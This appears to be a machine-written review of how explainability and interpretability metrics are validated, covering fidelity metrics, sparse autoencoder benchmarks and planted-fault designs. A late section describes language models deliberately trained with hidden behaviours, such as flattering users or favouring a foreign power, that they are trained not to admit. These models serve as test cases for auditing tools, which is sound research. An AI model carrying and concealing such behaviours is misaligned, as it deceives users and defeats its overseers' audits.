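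In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees to test whether fidelity metrics are valid. A tree predicts by checking one pixel after another, so anyone can see which pixels it used for a given image. They trained one tree on pictures of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar pictures with textured backgrounds. The explanation for each image marked the pixels the tree checked, weighted by how well each check separates the training data. They treated these explanations as perfect and calculated four fidelity metrics on 2,000 images from each set.

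| Metric | Perfect score, according to the study | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use. The scores are far from the expected values, but some of those expected values are doubtful. For example, Region Perturbation averages the fall in the model's output as regions are replaced. In this data, the correct output is 0.25 for a picture with one square and 0 for an empty picture. Removing the square from a perfect model's input therefore lowers the output by only 0.25, so no explanation could reach a score of 1 that way.

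The weights are also questionable because they measure how useful a check was across the training data, whereas the two faithfulness metrics compare attributions with changes in the output for one image. Suppose a tree checks pixel 1 and then pixel 2, and the first check has the larger weight. For a particular image, changing pixel 1 may lead to another branch with the same prediction, while changing pixel 2 alters the prediction. A low score would then correctly reflect the effects on this image, even though the explanation identifies the correct pixels. This is a target mismatch, because the weights don't measure those effects.

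The test also uses only explanations that are supposed to be perfect, so a metric that gave every explanation full marks would pass. A metric can instead be tested on bad explanations. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that some established metrics rejected almost none of a set of explanations known to be unfaithful.

### Comparing an explanation with its reverse

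If the best possible score differs from image to image, a raw score of 0.22 could be excellent or mediocre. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose comparing each explanation with a version that ranks the features in reverse. The attributions (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4), for example, become (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). The quality gap estimate (QGE) is the difference between the two scores:

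QGE = score(explanation) − score(reversed explanation).

Suppose two explanations both score 0.22, but reversing their feature order gives scores of 0.03 and 0.21. In the first case, the order of the features matters a lot, and the explanation has it roughly right. In the second, the metric hardly distinguishes the explanation from its reverse.

Testers more often subtract the score of a random explanation, so the result varies with which one is drawn. Eiras-Franco and colleagues compared this method with QGE on small tables with nine or ten features, where they could score every possible ranking, up to 3,628,800 for one input. On the ten-feature table, QGE put about 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original metric. The random method matched this only when the scores of more than six random explanations were averaged.

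They also used a combined reliability score, from 0 to 1, which is higher when a metric stays stable under small changes to the model or input and reacts to disruptive ones. For a deletion metric on ImageNet, QGE scored 0.85, compared with 0.63 for subtracting one random explanation. The difference was negligible for metrics that compare heatmaps with a marked region. QGE also offered little advantage for Faithfulness Correlation, which often gives different results on the same input.

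QGE cancels any bias that affects both rankings equally, such as when an image's output collapses whatever the tester removes, but not a bias that depends on the ranking. For example, if a metric rewards explanations for ranking edges first, the original's score may rise and the reversed version's may fall, so the gap between them can include the bias twice. Testing whether QGE preserves the original metric's order cannot reveal such a bias, because the test treats that order as correct.

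### When several metrics agree

A fidelity metric can also be tested by checking whether it ranks explainers the same way as other fidelity metrics. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 13 explainers, eight datasets and four models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Five of the fidelity metrics correlated strongly with one another, including a deletion metric, sufficiency and both faithfulness metrics from the decision-tree study. Sensitivity-N, which tests whether attributions add up to the change in output, correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest.

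Saifullah and colleagues traced the failure of Monotonicity and Infidelity to correlate with the other metrics to a lack of variation in their scores. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features are removed or restored, and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to break the pattern, so most explanations got 0. The version of Infidelity that adds noise to the input gave almost the same score to every explainer except two based on attention. This lack of variation is a better reason to distrust the two metrics in this setting than the missing correlation, since a sound metric could also differ from the others by measuring a different aspect of fidelity.

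The agreement among the other five metrics is weaker evidence of their validity than it seems. All five remove features and record the model's output, and the study used the same replacement values for every metric and explainer, so an error caused by those values would affect all five. The shared set-up may also have helped occlusion, which the study ranks as the most faithful explainer overall, because such tests favour explainers that alter the input in the same way.

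### An audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin tested the general quality metrics in the SAEBench suite by rerunning them on the same SAE, tracking them as SAEs train, and comparing them with known quality on synthetic data.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions, on the SAE's features. It removes the N features that one classifier depends on most, then subtracts the average damage to the other classifiers from the damage to that one. A high score means that a few features represent that profession without affecting the others. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. It then removes the N features most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The standard N is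 10 for both metrics.

For the rerun test, Chanin scored an SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. Depending on the metric, the standard deviation ranged from about 0.1% to 39% of the average score. The steadiest metrics included sae-probes, which tests how well one or a few features predict each of 113 concepts. The noisiest was TPP with N = 10, but the percentage makes it look worse than it is, because its average was only 0.025. Its standard deviation was 0.010, about the same as that of an older probing metric, but the older metric's average was 0.722, so its noise was only 1.2%.

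The standard deviation of a score across runs, s, determines the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2·s. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, a 95% test needs a difference of 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s. That is 0.008 for sae-probes with five features per concept and 0.086 for SCR with N = 500. An SCR gain of 0.05 from one run of each SAE with N = 500 therefore does not establish an improvement.

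The automated interpretability score also varied little between reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.004. This is compatible with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that such scores are very unstable, because Chanin averaged over 1,000 features, which removes most of the independent noise in single scores. The reruns used the same corpus and language models, so they could not reveal errors caused by those choices.

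### Scores that fall as training continues

In the training test, Chanin tracked four SAEs, spanning two designs and two sparsity levels, over 1.5 billion tokens. Most metrics rose, but TPP and SCR fell at many settings. For the synthetic-data test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on activations that a model generated from 16,384 known feature directions. The main measure of true quality matches SAE directions one-to-one with true directions and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The table combines the three tests.

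| Metric and features removed | Score over reruns | Trend in training | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 ± 0.010 | Rose for all four SAEs | −0.03 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 ± 0.010 | Fell for all four | +0.60 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 ± 0.008 | Fell for two of the four | +0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 ± 0.022 | Fell for all four | −0.64 |

The declines are too large to be noise between reruns. For one SAE, SCR at the standard setting fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured. But a decline proves the metric is bad only if longer training always improves the features. Training reduces reconstruction error, and an SAE might achieve this by learning features that are harder to separate or interpret.

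The training and synthetic tests also give conflicting results for TPP. With N = 10, TPP improves with training but does not correlate with true quality, while with N = 500 it correlates with true quality but does not improve with training. At least one of the tests must therefore be a poor guide for this metric, perhaps because the synthetic data differ from real activations. Chanin's advice to avoid TPP is still sensible, since no setting in the table passes both tests.

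The case against SCR is stronger. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations, but at SCR's standard setting it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE represents the unwanted attribute with only one or two features. Removing ten features then also removes unrelated ones, and removing 500 does much more harm. This would explain why SCR increasingly ranks worse SAEs higher as N, the number of features removed, grows.

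Probing did better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the probe could use 16 features. But it has trouble telling good SAEs apart. On single features, its accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one small design choice. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds, and saved nine usable snapshots of every run. For each metric the variation in scores then comes from the variant, the seed or the snapshot:

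share due to variant = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_snapshot).

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 metrics exceeded 20%. Four of the seven were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the fraction of features that ever activate. The others were two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL, a benchmark for editing single facts.

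For most of the metrics, a researcher who trains each variant once could therefore pick a winner by luck. The metrics may not be at fault, because the variants differ in reconstruction but nobody knows whether they differ in interpretability. If they don't, a metric that shows no difference is correct.

The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 for the four very different SAEs in the training test and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Even two versions of the same probing metric, with one and ten features, had a correlation of −0.4 on the similar SAEs. We should expect noise to cause part of this drop. If only a quarter of the variance in each of two metrics reflects quality and the rest is independent noise, their correlation will be 0.25 even though they measure the same quality. Low agreement on similar SAEs therefore does not show that the metrics measure different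 things, but it means the choice of metric can determine which SAE ranks first.

Chanin's clearest example of a repeatable score that misses a fault comes from an SAE with a scrambled decoder. Its features are active on the same text as before, but each one now adds another feature's direction to the model. The sae-probes score was 0.881 before and after scrambling, with almost no variation between runs, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both metrics check only which text a feature is active on. The RAVEL score, which depends on how features affect the model's output, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A team that wants to edit a model's behaviour therefore could not rely on sae-probes, even though it was the most repeatable metric in the audit.

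### Trained, untrained and random features

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on SAEs for image models, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. One existing metric, which measures whether images that activate the same feature resemble each other, hardly changed. Another, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

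CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the original model stay close together in the SAE. Random weights can preserve such distances well, so the high score may be correct, but it doesn't measure interpretability.

Only the study's own two metrics clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones in all the tests. One matches groups of features to attributes that people have labelled, such as a striped belly on a bird. The other uses pairs of images edited to differ in one attribute, and checks whether the matched features switch on or off as they should. The two metrics still disagreed. As one type of SAE grew, its matching score on bird pictures mostly rose, while its score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues consider the second metric a necessary check on the first, because a feature can coincide with an attribute without representing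 it. The comparison with untrained SAEs could not have revealed this disagreement, since both metrics passed it.

### From synthetic cases to real models

Tomsett and colleagues first tried to create correct heatmaps using simple models and images generated from known rules. They report in a footnote, without numerical results, that this did not indicate how the metrics behaved with more complex models and data. Validating a metric on a decision tree or an artificial set of features may have the same limitation.

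To test how well the synthetic results generalize, Chanin changed how often the artificial features occur or how much their strength varies. The correlation between SCR and true quality was 0.65 in the original data and 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10 in the three variations. Chanin counts this spread against SCR, but each variation had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two random rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. One version of the probing metric ranged even more widely, from 0.00 to 1.00, and Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between true quality and sparsity. These samples are too small to show which metric would be reliable on real data.

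Some metrics cannot have a synthetic test of this kind. Automated interpretability needs text that a language model can describe, and RAVEL needs a language model to edit. For these, researchers can damage a real SAE in a known way and check that the score falls, as Chanin did with the scrambled decoder. They don't need to know the model's true features, but they do need to be confident that the damaged version is worse. This tests the metric on the model of interest, but a scrambled decoder is a much cruder fault than the differences between competing SAEs. Adding the damage in small steps would show how large that kind of fault has to be before the score falls.

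## Which study designs tell the sources of error apart?

Researchers can isolate a source of error by changing it and holding the others fixed. For example, scrambling an SAE's decoder tests a metric because the model, the text and the scoring procedure stay the same. A single score from one model and one set of annotations can't separate the sources of error, because there is nothing to compare it with.

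### Two explainers and two kinds of model

In the earlier chest X-ray example, a classifier can use the lesion or a scanner tag. Suppose a tester has many trained models, half of which use only the lesion and half only the tag. Explainer 1 reports the model's feature 90% of the time and otherwise reports the other feature. Explainer 2 always reports the lesion. The tester scores each explainer by how often it matches the annotations, first using annotations that all correctly name the lesion, then using a set in which 10% wrongly name the tag.

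| Explainer | Annotations | Lesion models | Tag models | Average score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | All correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10% wrong | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10% wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The average score ranks the explainers in the wrong order. Explainer 1 would average 0.5 even if it were right only 60% of the time, because its two scores would then be 0.6 and 0.4. Splitting the results by model shows the problem, because Explainer 2 gets the same score on models that work in opposite ways.

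Wrong annotations shrink the gap between the two kinds of model but do not create one. Let p be how often an explainer reports the lesion for one kind of model, and e the share of wrong annotations. If the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the explainer's, the score is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

For Explainer 1 on lesion models, this is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Subtracting the score on tag models from the score on lesion models removes the first e, which gives

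true accuracy = ½ + gap / (2(1 − 2e)).

Explainer 1's gap is 0.64, so its accuracy is ½ + 0.64/1.6 = 0.9. Explainer 2's gap is zero, so its accuracy is ½ whatever e is.

A tester who doesn't know the annotation error rate e can only narrow down the source of the error. Scores of 0.82 and 0.18 fit both an explainer that is right 82% of the time with perfect annotations and a perfect explainer with 18% of the annotations wrong. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to change the annotations too, for example by asking more careful experts to re-annotate a sample of the images.

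The tester must also know which models use the tag. If a fifth of the supposed tag models really use the lesion, Explainer 1's score on that group rises from 0.1 to 0.26. With correct annotations, the explainer's accuracy then appears to be 0.82 instead of 0.9, because the tester has counted a mistake about the models as explainer error. Researchers therefore often plant a fault themselves and check that the model has learned it.

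### Planting a rule in the labels

*Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020) planted faults in text classifiers by changing training labels. It picked two words at random and gave every training review containing both words the same label, whichever was less common among those reviews. If the words are "cotton" and "candy" and the label is positive, the trained model should classify a complaint about cotton candy as positive, and a correct explanation should include those two words. The score is the share of the planted words that appear among the explainer's few top-ranked words, measured on test reviews whose labels the rule would change.

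Before scoring any explainer, the researchers discarded models that agreed with the planted rule on less than 90% of the reviews containing both words. They also tested logistic regression and decision trees, whose importance values can be read directly from the model, and these values always ranked the planted words at the top. On most of the less readable models, a simple "greedy" explainer, which removes words and records the change in output, did at least as well as LIME and SHAP.

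Sippy and colleagues found this surprising because the greedy explainer ignores interactions between words, but the choice of rule may explain it. When a rule requires both words, removing either one cancels it, so an explainer that tests words one at a time credits both. A rule that requires only one of the two would create the same redundancy as in the deletion tests, and the explainer would miss both words.

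A model can also follow the planted rule by using words that nearly always occur with the planted ones, and a correct explainer then loses points. To address this, Sippy and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random word pairs and use the scores only to compare explainers. But if the model uses substitute words in a fifth of the runs, an explainer that is always right about the model averages 0.8 however many runs there are, while one that finds the planted words from the data alone averages 1. Testing both explainers on models trained with the original labels would expose the second, which would still name the planted words.

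### Planting faults in images

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced four faults at different steps between data and prediction. They placed all birds on sky backgrounds and all dogs on bamboo forest backgrounds, flipped 10% of the training labels, replaced trained weights with random ones, and gave networks images unlike their training images.

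The network classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. It may have used the animals as well. Pictures of birds in front of bamboo would have shown whether it followed the animal or the background when the two conflicted.

The explainers' scores on this fault depended heavily on the reference. The first reference was a mask that gave all the importance to the background. Thirteen of the 15 explainers scored 0.44 to 0.70 against it on a similarity measure (SSIM), and the other two scored below 0.08. The second reference weighted this mask by the explainer's own heatmap of the background without the animal. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, scored 0.075 against the first reference and 0.98 against the second, where it had the highest score of any explainer.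 Because the second reference comes partly from the explainer under test, an explainer scores higher when its heatmaps with and without the animal are similar.

In their experiment with flipped labels, Adebayo and colleagues did not check that the network had learned the wrong labels. They compared heatmaps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, so they concluded that the explainers might be ineffective at identifying mislabelled images. But the network trained with flipped labels had a training accuracy of 93.2%. If that accuracy was scored against the flipped labels, and the network got every unflipped image right, it reproduced only about a third of the flipped labels. Where it had not learned the wrong label, a correct explanation should hardly differ between the two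 networks.

With the unfamiliar images, the result depended heavily on the similarity measure. For the same pictures of clothing, the plain gradients of a network trained on clothing and those of one trained on handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. The heatmaps looked alike because both networks received the same image, but the pixel rankings were unrelated.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate the models as quality testers, using heatmaps. The participants firmly rejected the models with flipped labels or random weights, but mostly because the predictions were visibly wrong. They were less certain about the model that used backgrounds. A study of whether explanations help people find faults therefore needs a comparison group that sees only the predictions.

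### Crossing the models with the inputs

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included such a group and also checked the models more strictly. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. To measure a model's reliance on the planted signal, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then moved to the signal's class. They classified a model as spurious if it moved more than 85% of the images, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

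They then explained both kinds of model on images with and without the signal. The table shows how closely the heatmaps matched the tag on images that contained it. A good explainer should score high on the spurious model and low on the normal one.

| Explainer | Bone age, spurious | Bone age, normal | Dog breeds, spurious | Dog breeds, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
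| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The explainers look worse on dogs than on bone age once the normal models are considered, although they look better on the spurious models alone. For dog breeds, the heatmaps matched the tag almost as well when the model did not rely on it as when it did, and the plain gradient matched it better when the model did not. Some of that attribution may be correct, because the check for normal models counts only changed predictions. A tag can shift a model's output without changing the predicted class, as probably happened with Clark and colleagues' watermarks.

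A user who doesn't suspect a tag may inspect only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing heatmaps from the two kinds of model on clean images, and took high similarity to mean that the heatmaps would not alert the user. For bone age, the gradient's SSIM was 0.37, which is weak similarity by their rule of thumb. But they did not compare two normal models, so some or all of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. A correct heatmap may also show little on a clean image, since there is no tag to highlight.

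In a half-blinded study of 200 users, some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal and others did not. Participants rejected the spurious dog-breed model only when they knew about the possible signals and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies. Their median rating was 2 out of 5, compared with 4 when participants saw only the model's predictions.

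### Replacing the user with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, accounted for variation between training runs by using many models. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks in each group to guess which group a network came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 30 in each group. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier found no useful information in the explanations.

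This baseline makes useless explanations easy to recognise. On a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the earlier measure of how well a heatmap matches a known signal, close to the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The noise heatmaps had a divergence score of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for the ideal ones. Ideal heatmaps can't reach a divergence score of 1 because some images contain neither the signal nor the class it belongs to, and correct explanations of the two groups are then identical.

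With real networks, Integrated Gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on simple flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on drawings of solid objects. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about shortcuts that people cannot see. But some of the scores are suspiciously high, because on the solid objects the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images from unrelated classes that lacked the signal, where an ideal explainer's output would contain no useful information. The classifier may have detected a side effect of training on altered data rather than the shortcut itself.

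A divergence score also doesn't test whether an explanation is true. An explainer that always named the wrong feature would score 1, because its reports would let a classifier identify the model perfectly. The score would still match true accuracy in the example with the lesion and the tag, at 0.9 for Explainer 1 and 0.5 for Explainer 2. The classifier also has to be trained on models with the shortcut it is meant to detect, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have such models.

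### Checking how much the model learned

Newer studies pay more attention to whether a model has adopted the planted feature. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares a model's performance on recordings with and without the planted sound. If the model does significantly better on recordings with the sound, the explanation should name it. Otherwise, the study scores the explanation as it would for a model trained on clean data. This is better than assuming the model adopted the feature, but a small test set could hide a weak shortcut, and an explainer that correctly found it would lose points.

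*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the fault by adding a shortcut to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As a model depends more on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the importance an explainer assigns to the real concepts should fall too. For one explainer, PCBM, the correlation between accuracy and importance was instead negative (−0.84) on photographs of faces. Its attributions rose sharply at 100%, where the classifier no longer worked on clean images. A single extreme level can dominate a correlation like this, so the whole curve is more informative than the coefficient alone.

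Cases in which the shortcut and the correct answer conflict directly test whether a model relies on the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a coloured patch in pictures of dogs, then adds it to pictures of ships to see whether the model classifies the ships as dogs. *UNMASK* (2026) uses conflicts that already exist in the training texts. It measures how often the model predicts the label that usually goes with a cue when the correct label is different, and compares this with texts that lack the cue. This method needs no edited inputs, but it could miss a shortcut if the model has memorised the training labels, and texts with the cue may differ from the rest in other ways.

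Researchers can apply the same check to faults they did not plant. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) used film reviews that mention a rating, such as 8/10. Inverting the rating changed the predicted sentiment in 34% of the reviews, so the classifier was using it. Integrated Gradients listed a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words in 78% of the reviews, and a new method that also searches the most influential training reviews did so in 99%.

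The new method's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean it is more accurate. Two-thirds of the predictions did not change after the inversion, and in some of those reviews the rating may have mattered little. The test shows that the classifier uses ratings in general, whereas each explanation concerns a single review. Pezeshkpour and colleagues could have compared each explanation with the change in output for the same review.

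### Planted behaviours in language models

Planted faults have also become a common way to test tools for auditing language models. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a foreign power, and not to admit it. An automated investigator did best with tools that only question the model, although tools that inspect the model's activations sometimes helped. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

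Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, isolated the effect of the training method used to plant a behavior in a model. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model. They also checked that the quirk rarely appeared in other contexts. They then tested whether four tools for reading or changing activations could reveal the quirk.

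Success still varied greatly between training methods, and their ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the type of model. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, and usually much harder when the model had learned them by imitating another model. A tool's score on one model with a planted quirk is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find the same behaviour acquired in another way. The tool and the behaviour stay the same, so this variation comes from the choice of test model, and it counts as evaluator error when the score is meant to apply to models in general.

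In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that planting a behaviour in a model can also damage the model. They recommend checking that the model shows the behaviour when it should and only then, keeps its general abilities, and still produces natural text and activations. They retrained 80 published models, each with a hidden decision rule, using a gentler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens, which translates activations into words, tended to improve at revealing the rule. Among 19 models built with Szablewski and colleagues' recipes, the logit lens likewise did better on models with more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

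These results seem to conflict with Szablewski and colleagues' concern that common planting methods make hidden behaviours unrealistically easy to find. Both could be right, since narrow training may leave an obvious trace of the behaviour while damaging what the logit lens needs. The correlation of 0.76 can't settle this because the 19 models share three quirks and a few recipes. Wang and colleagues propose blending a planted model back towards the original, which reduces the damage but also tends to weaken the behaviour. An experiment would therefore have to match the behaviour's strength again to measure the effect of damage alone.

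### When several explanations fit equally well

All these designs assume that there is one right answer to what the model relied on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that for many common questions there isn't. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis reported activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The equivalent in AI is an analysis that finds an explanation in a null model. The paper distinguishes four types of failure:

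- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the analysis ignores how many comparisons it made.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind describes the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, which is target mismatch.

To detect explanations that a random network would also produce, the paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised networks and computing

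p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing on every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from random ones on any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A probe for where places are located also beat its random baseline in the final layers of a Pythia model, although much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

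The paper says that no "dead salmons" (false findings) can remain after a test against fully random networks, but a threshold of 0.05 still allows a false finding in up to one in 20 tests where there is no real effect. Testing many layers raises the chance of at least one false finding, which was the problem in the original dead salmon study. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require p to be at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach.

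Adding more random networks would not solve non-identifiability, because several incompatible explanations can all pass the test. The paper shows this with a model that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. An explanation names the parts that matter, and the tester sets the others to 0. On ordinary inputs, keeping A alone, B alone or both always gives the correct output. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out keeping both, but A and B remain tied. Swapping them doesn't change the model, so no neutral rule can choose between them.

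Further interventions break the tie. Suppose the tester also sets A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 and B to 1, and checks each explanation's predictions. An explanation that leaves out a part predicts that changing that part has no effect. The table gives the share of wrong predictions if X is 0 or 1 equally often and the five tests have equal weight.

| Explanation | Errors on ordinary inputs | Errors over all five tests |
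|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The explanation "A alone" fails when the tester sets B to 1 and X is 0, because the model then outputs 1 while the explanation predicts 0. It also fails when the tester sets A to 0 and X is 1. Only the explanation "A and B" is right every time.

Whether an explanation can be identified therefore depends on the question as well as the model. If the question is only which parts are enough to produce the output, adding annotators, reruns or explainers cannot single out A or B. A tester whose reference names A would penalise an explainer for naming B, although both answers are correct. The result to report is that either part is enough. Asking about more interventions can only narrow the set of perfect explanations, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which interventions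 will separate the candidates. The paper's claim that most common interpretability tasks have this problem rests on a review of earlier failures, not a proof, so it is unclear how often better interventions would solve it.

### Choosing a design

A study can combine several designs without repeating model training, its most resource-intensive step, for each combination. Crossing two kinds of model with two explainers, two sets of annotations and two scoring procedures gives 16 combinations, but the researchers have to train only the two kinds of model. The table lists the main options, including hand-set networks such as those in *WOMBAT* and the audit of failed descriptions by Li and colleagues.

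| Design | What it isolates | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same explainer and annotations, models that use different features | Explainer error from ignoring the model | The tester knows which feature each model uses | Training two groups of models |
| Same explanations, second set of annotations | Label error in the reference | The new annotators don't repeat the old mistakes | Expert time |
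| Same inputs, corrected training labels | Model error caused by label error | Differences exceed the variation between training runs | Relabelling and repeated training |
| Planted fault with a check on behaviour | Explainer error on that fault | The model uses the planted feature and no substitute | Training, plus test cases where the fault and the correct answer conflict |
| Hand-set network | Explainer error | The same failures occur in trained networks | Skilled design work |
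| Same analysis on random networks | The part of a score that needs no learned mechanism | The random networks lack the mechanism but are otherwise comparable | At least 20 repeats of the analysis |
| Same explanations, different scoring procedure | Evaluator error | Both procedures measure the same property | Computing time |
| Hand audit of low scores | The shares of label, explainer and evaluator error among failures | The auditor can recognise a correct explanation | Reading time for each case |
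| More interventions on the same model | Explanations that fit only the original test | The altered inputs or activations are still meaningful | Computing time, which grows quickly for combinations |
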